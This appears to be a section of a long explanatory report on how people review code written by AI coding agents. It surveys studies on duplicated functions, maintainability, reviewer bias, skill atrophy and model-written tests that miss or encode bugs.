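Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotion in review comments on 3,858 changes from a wider set of Python projects. Most comments were neutral, whether an agent or a person had written the change. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's changes more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so they miss redundancy.

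Reviewers may relax when a model is the author, but their tone is a weak guide to what they noticed. People may have less reason to get angry with a machine, and a reviewer can politely ask for a duplicate to be removed. The emotion model was trained on general English and may misread technical remarks. The study also did not check whether reviewers had missed the functions that scored high. Experiments that change only the code's stated author are a better test of whether reviewers relax.

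Newer models still rewrite code they could have called. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI and three Chinese models (DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3). They built 75 series of five programming tasks inside established Python libraries. Each task called for functions that already existed, either in the library or in the agent's own earlier work. The agent began each task in a new session, but its earlier code was still in place, and it was given a list of the functions it had written.

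Agents read 84% of the library code they needed at the first task but only 35% at the fifth. They opened nearly all of their own earlier functions throughout, but the share they called fell from 84% at the second task to 69% at the fifth. Ma and colleagues counted a function as rewritten if the agent did not call it but did call at least 80% of the functions it depends on. After one task, 14% of the series of tasks contained a rewritten function, and after five tasks 51% did. The share of tests the agents passed barely changed over the same period, so someone who relied on the test results would not have noticed these changes.

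The true amount of duplication may be higher, because the count excluded functions that call fewer than three others, such as the shop's `eur`. But the researchers designed every task so that reuse was the right answer, and they did not compare the models with human programmers, who would also miss things in a library new to them. They also did not test the strongest models of 2026, which may reuse more. Of the four models tested, DeepSeek's rewrote far less than the others.

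People who set tasks for an agent may be able to get it to reuse more of its earlier code. When Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-plus no information about its earlier work, it called 30% of the functions it should have reused. With a short list of those functions and encouragement to use them, it called 68%. With the full source code instead, it called 29%. The list and the encouragement were given together, so either could have caused the increase.

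### Code that is hard to build on

Code smells matter because they are supposed to make later changes harder. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took real programming tasks with known solutions and removed the bodies of the functions each task concerned. An agent rewrote those functions, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the same tests as the human original. Then an agent attempted the real task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's.

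Agents did worse when they built on agent code than on human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test collection. The largest drop was from 45% of tasks solved to 32%. The four models date from 2025 and early 2026. The comparison may also slightly favour the human code, because the original developers devised the next task with that code in front of them. Human maintainers might not have trouble where an agent does.

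Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were the clearest predictors of the failures, while the standard measures of size and complexity that static analysis tools use to flag smells mostly did not predict them. Suppose the shop's original function stopped with an error when a product had no price, and the agent's version treated the price as zero. Both would pass tests in which every product has a price, but a later change that relied on the error would fail with the agent's version. A reviewer could see the difference in the changed lines, but would need to know how errors are supposed to behave in the rest of the shop's code to see that it matters.

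### Neat code and automatic checks

Before coding agents, reviewers could reasonably treat neat code as a sign of care. Clear names, consistent formatting and helpful comments take a person effort, and a programmer who makes that effort has often also looked around the codebase and thought about where the new code belongs. Sloppy code was a reason to review more closely.

A model produces neat code whether or not it has opened the relevant files. In Kraishan's data, comments made up 6.5% of the added lines in the median GitHub Copilot change and 7.6% in the median Claude Code change, while the median human change had none. Molison and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which ChatGPT's code had more consistent names than code recommended from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. Good names still make code easier to read, but a reviewer can no longer infer much from them about whether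 the author looked for `eur`.

Static analysis can take over much of the search for local smells, such as unused variables, overlong functions and code that catches and ignores every error. It finds fewer of the smells that depend on what the code is for. *AI-Assisted Code Review and Quality Assurance* (Saher, 2026), a master's thesis, tested SonarQube on 264 samples of Java code, half of them labelled as smelly. SonarQube raised no false alarms but found only 20 of the 132 smelly samples. It caught 12 of 29 overlong functions and 8 of 35 God Classes, but none of the 33 cases of Feature Envy and none of the 35 cases of Data Class, a class that holds data and does nothing with it.

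The samples were a small, hand-picked set, and the labels are the kind of judgement people disagree on. Two AI models found 80 and 86 of the same 132, with a few false alarms, which is one reason for companies to try AI reviewers.

Automatic checks for duplication have a similar gap. Many compare the text or structure of the code, so they can find a block pasted into another file, even with the variables renamed. But `format_price` and `eur` have almost no text in common, and one builds groups of three digits in a loop while the other uses Python's built-in formatting to add the commas. Such a check would not flag the agent's change, and the tests would still pass.

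## Do reviewers judge AI-written code differently from a colleague's?

A reviewer who learns that a model wrote a change might trust the model and check less, or distrust it and check more. The model's mistakes may also be harder to see than a colleague's, whatever the reviewer believes. Researchers have run several experiments on how believing that a model wrote the code affects reviewers, but very few on how visible the model's mistakes are.

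### Why reviewers might miss more

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, makes the fullest case for expecting worse reviews of AI-written code. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will fail. Spinellis calls this a control gate. With an agent, someone who understands none of the code can get a change that passes every automatic check. The only safeguard left is the person's own sense of having understood the code, which is unreliable. Spinellis cites research showing that people greatly overestimate how well they understand devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

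Only the author of a change ever had to understand it. The online shop's reviewer could always approve a change he hadn't understood, but he could assume that the programmer who wrote it had. If an agent wrote the change and the person who prompted it hasn't read the code, perhaps nobody has understood it.

Spinellis also expects a model's mistakes to look different from a person's. People make mistakes because they are tired, forget a step or apply a rule where it doesn't fit, and a reviewer who thinks about the problem differently can often notice them. A language model builds code from likely continuations, so its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. Spinellis offers no measurements for this claim, and people also write faulty code that looks right, such as the swapped values that most of Baum and colleagues' reviewers missed in a large change.

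Automation bias, people's tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs, would make things worse. People accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems the machine did not raise, so a reviewer might let a duplicated function through or fail to notice a missing test. Research has mostly looked at machines that advise a person, and the nearest equivalent in code review is an AI reviewer's comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which a model's review shifted expert developers' attention. The developers reported more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. A change written by a model is work to be judged rather than advice, so automation bias may not carry over to reviewing it.

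Spinellis and Monperrus share this worry, but Spinellis asks reviewers to be more vigilant, while Monperrus sees it as a reason to leave most reviewing to agents.

### Experiments that change only the label

The simplest way to test whether reviewers' beliefs about the author matter is to show them the same code under different labels. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 37 students as they reviewed changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests if they believed that an automatic repair tool had produced the code. Yet their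 participants were more comfortable giving a critical task to such a tool. Both experiments came before language models could write much useful code, so few of the participants can have worked with one.

Reviewers who use AI themselves seem to care less whether an author used it. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same penalty among 447 engineers at Microsoft, 98% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the author had used AI and whether the author's title was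 junior or senior engineer.

The sentence about AI had no detectable effect on how the Microsoft engineers rated the code or its author, and the results rule out a penalty as large as the Chinese one. The junior title did lower the ratings of identical code, so information about an author can sway professional reviewers. But the sentence about AI was easy to overlook, and it described a person using AI as a tool, not an agent working alone. Butler and colleagues also collected ratings and counted comments, but they did not measure how many of the planted bugs the engineers found.

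Spinellis worries that people accept wrong code, and Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it, of the kind GitHub users can accept with one click. The revision was right or wrong, the code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no sign that it mattered more in complex code.

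Strong automation bias in code review should have appeared in this experiment, because accepting a suggestion took one click and rejecting it took thought. Even an experiment of this size could miss a small effect. But the complexity of AI-written code probably matters more than reviewer bias. If agents write larger or more complicated changes than people do, reviewers will let more mistakes through, whether or not the code is labeled as AI-written.

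### Looking longer

Labelling code as AI-written may change how people read it even if it does not change what they decide. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The code came from versions of popular open-source projects from before October 2021, so people had written all of it. The researchers planted faults and code smells in the files, then labelled some passages by highlighting them and adding a comment with the name of a fictional AI tool, the date and the prompt. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

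Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, spending about five extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15, and about 15 extra seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage. The label made no real difference on very short passages. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, because the jumps are short when people read line by line and long when they skim. The label did not change the length of the jumps, so the researchers concluded that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

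The belief that a model wrote the code may not explain the extra time. The label stood out on the screen and contained a prompt, which 14 participants used in their review. Some went back and forth to check that the code matched the prompt. A highlighted note with a colleague's instructions might have held their attention just as long. Khojah and colleagues also did not count how many of the planted faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews.

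Twelve of the 32 said they had judged the labelled code by different standards, which depended on what they thought of AI. People who trusted it expected sound logic and concentrated on style and consistency, while people who distrusted it checked the logic.

In an older experiment that used a model's real mistakes, telling people that a model had written the code did help. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, most of them students, three small Java programs containing faulty code by GitHub Copilot. In a zoo program, Copilot had given a lion feathers instead of fur. The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code, and this half repaired it better, searched more and reported a higher mental workload. The others often did not realise that a model had written it.

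These participants knew they had to check and repair the code, so any extra effort had a clear target. Many were also beginners in Java, and the researchers had worded the prompts so that Copilot would make mistakes. In an ordinary review, a label saying that AI generated the code is more like a general request to be careful, whereas the request that helped Braz and colleagues' reviewers was specifically about security flaws. Khojah and colleagues make a related recommendation, that companies should define how people are to check AI-written code instead of asking for extra care.

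### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers report a large difference. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written changes. Respondents answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes mostly generated by AI. At the outset, 64.9% trusted the AI-written changes less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. The gap was about the same for experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

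| Respondents who | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| have high or very high trust at the outset | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| approve and note the doubt if they can't verify a part in time | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

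To check difficult logic, 65.0% of respondents would run or inspect tests for an AI-written change, compared with 52.1% for a human-written one. But they were less willing to accept passing tests as sufficient for the AI-written change, which makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests.

Rahman and colleagues also asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 225 people who replied, 158 described them as harder. The most common reason, which 41% of the 158 gave, was that the model lacks context about the project, its business rules or its earlier decisions. About 30% said they could not tell what the author intended, and as many missed having a person who could answer for the code. Spinellis's reason, that wrong code looks convincing, came from 29%. One respondent wrote that such code "often looks correct but in fact is not". Other complaints were needless complexity and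 duplication (27%), the volume of code (27%) and weak tests or explanations (16%).

The reason reviewers gave most often also applies to `format_price`, which duplicated a function the shop already had. Respondents seem partly aware that such problems lie outside the changed lines. When ranking how they spend their review time, they placed inspecting the surrounding code higher for AI-written changes than for human ones. But they placed weighing design and maintainability lower, although more than a quarter of those who found AI-written changes harder to review had complained about complexity and duplication.

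Their trust also depended surprisingly little on which AI was involved. 32% said that the tool's reputation influenced them, while 58% named the prompter's expertise. It would still help to know which agent was used, because the agents that Kraishan compared differed considerably.

The survey probably exaggerates the contrast. Respondents knew that the researchers were comparing human and AI authors, and they answered each question about human changes first, with the AI version on the same page, which encourages people to give a different answer the second time. Respondents may also have had different kinds of change in mind, such as a colleague's small fix and a stranger's large contribution. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. For AI changes, reasoning through the critical cases became the main ground for approval, yet the share who would mentally run the code fell from 56% to 46%.

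### Why answers and behaviour differ

People do not seem to know exactly how a label affects them. In the eye-tracking experiment, some participants believed that they had reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements had not changed. Twenty of the 32 said that their approach had not changed, yet even they tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. A test manager who trusted AI more than people said that he gave little attention to AI-labelled code unless he had time to spare, but the recording showed that he spent longer on it.

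These small errors of self-observation can't explain why nearly two thirds of survey respondents trust AI-written changes less while Singh and colleagues found no supported effect of the label. The survey and the experiments may have compared different things. In the survey, 78% of respondents said that an author's track record influences how much they trust a human change, and 73% named the author's familiarity with that part of the code. The experiments remove both influences because the human author is an invented stranger, whereas a reviewer at work compares the model with a colleague. The label "AI" could therefore have little effect on its own, and reviewers could still trust AI-written changes less because they don't come from a colleague they know.

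Blocking a change in a questionnaire also has no consequences for the respondent, whereas at work the reviewer delays a colleague and has to look at the change again later. Records of real reviews show a modest difference in the direction that respondents describe. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could be due to stricter reviewers, worse code or agents that need more correction to reach the same result. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues found that comments on agents' changes are also calmer in tone. Many agent-written changes get no human review.

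### Whether a model's mistakes are harder to see

None of the label experiments can test Spinellis's claim that a model's mistakes are harder to see, because they show reviewers the same code, with the same mistakes, under both labels. In the eye-tracking experiment, people wrote all of the code and the researchers planted the faults. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, Copilot wrote all of the faulty code. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare how often reviewers find mistakes in code written by a model and in code written by people.

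METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares reviews of AI-written and human-written code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human ones without telling them which were which. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems with automatic tests, and most of the AI-written changes had passed those tests. The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human changes. After allowing for the good human changes they turned down, METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

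Some of these rejections concerned style, but in others the maintainers judged that the code did not solve the problem or that it broke something else. So careful reviewers who know a project can find serious mistakes in AI-written code without a label to warn them, including mistakes that tests have missed. But METR had no list of all the mistakes in each change, so it could not measure what share of them the maintainers found. The human changes had also passed a real review years earlier, which had probably removed their worst faults. They were short, at about 17 lines on average. The newest AI model dates from 2025.

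*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the merged changes that introduced them. Agents' and people's changes introduced bugs at rates that mostly did not differ significantly, and the agents' rate fell during the period studied. This is mildly reassuring, since a collapse in review quality should have pushed the agents' rate up. But the rate depends on both how many mistakes an author makes and how many the reviewer misses. Agents may make fewer mistakes than people while reviewers miss a larger share of them. People may also give agents easier tasks.

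### The experiment that would settle it

In a proper test, current agents and human programmers would each carry out the same set of tasks in a real project. The researchers would keep the versions that pass the project's tests, because those are the ones that reach a reviewer. They would then look for the remaining defects as thoroughly as they could, with extra tests, several independent inspectors and, if possible, months of use. Reviewers who know the project would each receive some versions by agents and some by people. The label saying whether an agent or a person wrote the code would be true, false or missing, at random. The researchers would count the defects the reviewers found, their false alarms and the minutes they spent.

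Researchers should match the tasks that agents and humans work on, but not the defects in their code. If agents make more mistakes of the kinds that are hard to see, such as a wrong assumption about another file, then pairing each one with a human mistake of the same kind would remove the difference the researchers are looking for.

The hardest part of the experiment is listing the defects. The list would omit any mistake that every inspector missed, and those mistakes matter most to Spinellis's claim. If agents make more of them, the experiment would make agents' mistakes look easier to find than they are. The experiment would also be expensive, because the reviewers would need to know the code. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still called for controlled and field studies of automation bias, fatigue and reviewers' judgement of their own accuracy when they review AI-written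 changes.

The researchers would also have to count how many defects people and agents each leave before review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people leave ten defects in a batch of tasks and reviewers find 35% of them, so 6.5 remain on average. If agents leave six in the same batch and reviewers find only 20%, 4.8 remain. The reviewers would be doing much worse on the agents' code, as Spinellis fears, but customers would still encounter fewer bugs.

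## Does a reviewer need to have written code to judge it?

Most reviewers who know a project well got to know it by writing code for it, and coding agents are taking over that work. Programmers who worry about this make two claims, often together. One is that people can properly judge only code they have written themselves. The other is that people who stop writing code gradually get worse at judging anyone's. A company might have to act on one claim and not the other, since an engineer can stay in practice by writing a little code every week without writing any of the changes she approves.

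### What a program's makers know

The classic argument about authorship comes from Naur (1985). In *Programming as Theory Building*, he held that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up while making a program, and that the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of something can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

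Naur argued that the programmers' theory goes beyond the code and its documentation. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, say why it is as it is, and see which existing part a requested change resembles, and therefore where the change belongs. The online shop's programmer knows that the €50 limit applies after discount codes, and why she stores prices in cents. She could write those facts down, but it would be harder to write down how she would recognise that next year's free delivery for members belongs in the same function as that limit. Naur compared this to recognising a face or a tune, which people do without being able to state the rules.

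He supported the argument with two cases that he knew at first hand or from people directly involved. In one, a group had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and permission to ask for advice. Several of the proposals it sent to the first group for review ignored existing facilities that the documentation covered at length, and added patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's guidance. After about ten years the old structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made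 it useless.

The other case was a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who had worked on it since its design relied on their memory and the annotated code to diagnose faults. Other groups had full documentation and instruction from the producer, but regularly got stuck on problems those programmers could easily clear up.

The second compiler group made much the same mistake as the shop's agent, which wrote `format_price` when the shop already had `eur`. Tests do not catch such mistakes because, as Naur pointed out, programmers can usually make a change in several ways that all work. He thought that only someone with the theory could tell a natural extension from a patch, and that even simplicity and good structure made sense only in relation to the theory. His view is too strong for local smells, since any competent reader can see that a function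 is 200 lines long, but it is more convincing for duplicated logic and rules scattered over several files.

However, the original compiler programmers did all this as reviewers of proposals they had not written. They knew the program that the proposals would alter, so the case supports requiring reviewers to know the codebase, but gives no reason to require that they wrote the change. Naur also thought newcomers could acquire the theory by working closely with people who had it, much as a student learns a musical instrument. He considered it impossible to rebuild the theory from the text and documentation alone. Once the team that held the theory had broken up, he called the program dead, even if it was still running, and advised a new team to start afresh.

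### When there is an author to ask

Ordinary code review fits this account fairly well. Reviewers did not write the change, but they could ask the person who did why they wrote it that way. When an AI writes the change, the person who prompted it often cannot answer that question.

The reviewer can ask the agent that question and will get a fluent answer. But a new session of the agent usually has only the code and any notes the earlier session left, which is roughly what Naur's second group had, so its explanation may be a reconstruction. A reconstruction may be good enough, because an agent can search the codebase afresh for every question, which no newcomer in 1985 could do. But this helps only if the agent does the search, and in the tests by Ma and colleagues, agents read less of the existing library with each task.

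### Knowing the files

Naur had cases but no measurements. In 2015, Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, measured whether reviewers at Microsoft wrote more useful comments on files they knew. They asked seven developers to rate comments on their own changes, then labelled another 844 comments by hand. They used these ratings and labels to build a classifier, whose strongest signal was whether the developer who wrote the change had later edited code within a line of the comment. Of the comments it classified as useful, 89% had been labelled useful. They ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five products, including Bing and Office.

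When reviewers had reviewed a file before, 65% to 71% of their comments were useful, depending on the product, compared with 32% to 37% when they were reviewing it for the first time. The share kept rising until about the fifth review of the same file, then levelled off between 70% and 80%.

Having edited the file made less difference. At Bing, 71% of comments from reviewers who had changed the file were useful, compared with 60% from those who had not. At Exchange, the email server, the figures were 63% and 62%. Reviewers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Bosu and colleagues suggest this is because many teams let new developers review code before they may change it, so people making their first edit have usually learned the file by reviewing it. Either way, a programmer could become a useful reviewer of a file mostly by reading it.

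"Useful" here means useful to whoever wrote the change, so suggesting a tidier variable name can count as much as reporting a serious bug. Newcomers also score lower for asking questions, because Bosu and colleagues classed a question asked only to understand the code as not useful, since it did not improve the change. Part of the gap between first-time and returning reviewers therefore comes from newcomers trying to understand the code, as Naur would have wanted.

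Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, used a finer measure and got a different result. They sorted 2,500 review comments from OpenDev, a large open-source community formerly called OpenStack, into types by hand and weighted each type by how useful 160 of the community's developers considered it. Useful comments were significantly associated with the reviewer's coding experience, but not with having written or reviewed the files before. The sample may be too small to detect a modest effect, but a gap as wide as Microsoft's would probably have shown up. The benefit of knowing particular files may depend a good deal on the project and on what researchers count as useful.

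### Extending a stranger's code

If the makers' knowledge matters, a programmer who relies on AI might build less of it and leave code that others struggle with. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for others to develop further. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and developed it further without AI.

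Borg and colleagues timed the second group and scored its code with CodeHealth, a measure that starts at 10 for a file and falls with every code smell it detects. They found no significant difference in time or quality between people who inherited AI-assisted code and people who inherited code written without AI. Any advantage from AI assistance was small and very uncertain, though CodeHealth may have been slightly better where the original developer habitually used AI. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with an assistant.

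This is good evidence that people can take over code from a stranger who used AI as easily as from one who didn't. It does not refute Naur, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code, and nobody measured how much faster the people who wrote it would have been. One feature in one web application is also a much less demanding test than a compiler that several teams change over ten years.

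Two other limits matter more for reviewers of agents' work. First, Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when assistants completed lines or answered questions in a chat, so the developers in the first phase probably understood much of what they submitted. When Patel and colleagues later had agents build on agents' code, the agents usually did worse than on human code. Second, the participants in the second phase had to write working code, which required them to understand the existing code. A reviewer can approve code without that understanding, but can gain some of it by rewriting part of an agent's logic to check it.

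### Whether the skill fades

In November, Ekrem (2026) argued publicly for the second claim in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*. Ekrem compares programming to other skills that people learn by practice, such as long-distance running, where reading a book doesn't prepare anyone for an ultramarathon. Nine days later, Botmonster Tech agreed in *Stop writing code and you get worse at reviewing AI code* (2026), on the grounds that reviewers catch bugs with instincts they formed by writing code. The article's examples include AI-written database changes that twice locked a table of 300 million rows, but this example can't show that the same reviewers would have caught the problem a few years earlier.

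The comparison with sport is also a little unfair to reviewers, because someone who reviews code every day is practising part of the skill, unlike someone who only reads about running. The question is how much good reviewing depends on writing code, the part they neglect.

Experienced programmers disagree. In *Why write code in 2026*, Turnbull (2026) argues for writing some code by hand, though AI generates the vast majority of his. When he only reads and approves code, he feels less ownership and "slop flies under the radar". His complaint is mostly about attention, which can lapse and recover within a day. In *So I Will Never Write Code Again*, Danjou describes giving up writing code completely after 25 years. He still designs systems and reviews the output, and says the bottleneck was typing, never thinking. But he also believes that learning to code by hand still matters. Both learned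 that way, so their experience is weak evidence about people who never will.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, when an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, when a novice never becomes good. Ekrem's claim is about deskilling, but the best experiment so far is about how people learn something new.

### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. One task was to write a timer that printed every second while other functions ran. Half the participants could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write a complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas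 behind the library, skills that Shen and Tamkin consider important for checking AI-written code.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. It was narrowest on reading code, the part of the quiz closest to review. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although The Next Web calls them mostly junior, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

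Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
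| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the assistant debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The two people with the highest scores let the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, as a conscientious reviewer would. Four others also had the assistant write the code, but they pasted it in without asking anything and learned far less. Two people are very little evidence, and since participants chose their own approach, the curious ones may have been better learners. Still, the table counts against the idea that people learn what code does only by typing it.

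In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questioned within days whether Shen and Tamkin's paper proves that AI makes its users slower and dumber, which is what people were citing it for. The paper certainly doesn't show that AI makes them slower. Nobody in the experiment reviewed a change or lost a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because the user has less to think about when asking for work. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

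### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic (2025) asked its own staff about the same problem, surveying 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewing 53 of them. Some feared that heavy use of Claude, the company's model, could erode the coding skills they needed to check its work and so to use it well. The company calls this the paradox of supervision. One engineer worried less about being able to code without AI than about being able to use it safely for tasks that mattered.

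Another engineer complained about losing knowledge of the system. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, and so learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't gain that understanding, which Naur called the programmer's theory of the program. This may be the more serious loss for a reviewer, because a skilled programmer who no longer knows the codebase has no reason to suspect that `eur` exists.

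Others at Anthropic were not worried. One admitted to "atrophying in my skills as a software engineer" but expected those skills to return if needed. Another thought that people who worry about getting rusty are assuming that programming will one day go back to the way it was. Some do a task by hand now and then to stay sharp.

The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, and they were talking to their employer about its main product. Anthropic thinks this may have inflated their praise of Claude, which makes their worries somewhat more credible. The interviews are also dated. At the time, more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. By July 2026, Claude Code was writing most of the changes that the company's product engineers merged, which leaves them much less practice at writing code.

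### From learning to reviewing

Nobody seems to have measured whether programmers who stop writing code then find fewer defects in review. The closest evidence is the link Turzo and Bosu found between coding experience and useful comments. But people with more coding experience may differ in other ways, and the link cannot show what happens when they stop coding. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports early studies in which reliance on AI degraded the abilities of physicians as well as software engineers. Applying these results to code review assumes that reviewing skill behaves like the skills in those studies, and that regular reviewing isn't enough to maintain it. I expect some decline, especially in tracing why code fails, but I can only guess how large it would be.

 

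A large company could test this fairly cheaply by asking a randomly chosen half of a group of engineers to write some code by hand every week while the others leave all of it to agents. Every few months, both halves would review changes containing planted defects. In IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding*, Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, suggests an easier method, watching whether a developer's defect rate or number of security incidents goes up. But those figures also rise when agents write more code or worse code, so they are a poor measure of the developer's own skill.

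Meanwhile, advice differs. Cassidy Williams of GitHub tells developers who want to keep their manual skills to go on coding. Frederici, who no longer writes code for the business day to day, suggests that developers defend aloud their reasons for accepting the AI's output, which also prepares them to explain a change after it fails. Botmonster Tech recommends writing the riskiest 10% of the code by hand. Engineers who do this will know the part of the codebase where a missed defect would do the most harm, even if reviewing skill turns out not to fade.

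## What can be known about code that nobody has read?

Someone who approves a change without reading it still has some evidence about it, such as passing tests, automatic checks that found no problems, a smooth last release and the coding agent's summary. Most of this evidence is about whether the code behaves correctly, with very little about whether other people will be able to maintain it.

### Tests

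A passing test shows that the code gave the expected answer on one input. The value of a set of tests therefore depends on whether it includes the inputs on which the code goes wrong, and whether the expected answers are right.

Coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests, is a weak guide to the quality of the inputs, though teams often use it. The shop's two tests, with orders of €60 and €20, run every line of `checkout_total`, but they would still pass if the limit for free delivery were anywhere from €20.01 to €60.

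Wrong expected answers are the bigger danger when an agent writes both the code and the tests, because both can contain the same misunderstanding, as in the discount code example. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models solved short Python problems, and the researchers kept only the solutions that gave wrong answers but passed at least half of the official tests. They then asked the same model for tests both in the conversation that contained the faulty code and in a fresh session that contained only the problem description.

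Tests from the continued conversation caught about 14% of the faults, and tests from the fresh session caught 25%. Both sets ran between 95% and 99% of the lines. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, did not help much. The fresh session's tests were often less likely than the others to reach the faulty behaviour, so their advantage probably came from better expected answers.

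The models were small and the researchers had removed the easiest faults, so the gap matters more than the two percentages. But even the fresh session missed three quarters of the faults, probably in part because a model that has misread a request once will often misread it the same way again.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same thing with real bugs. They took 318 faulty methods from 17 Java projects, asked 11 models from 2025 to write tests for them, and ran each test on both the faulty and the repaired version. For example, one method that compares two pieces of text should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even when the program stores the two in different formats. The faulty version did not, and a model that saw it wrote a test requiring the two to be unequal.

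Such tests pass only while the bug is present. They made up 3.8% of the tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code, while 3.0% exposed the bug. Most of the other tests that ran successfully were unrelated to the bug. When the models saw the repaired code instead, only 0.5% of their tests required the bug and 8.5% exposed it. Using better models does not prevent the problem, because those that wrote the most bug-finding tests from repaired code also tended to write the most misleading tests from faulty code.

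An approver can therefore learn something by asking who wrote the tests and what they were based on. Reading the tests' inputs and expected answers also helps, and these are usually much shorter than the code. The shop's manager could spot the discount-code mistake from one line showing a discounted order and its total, without knowing any Python. But an agent that didn't account for discounts will not have written that line.

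### Tests generated from stated rules

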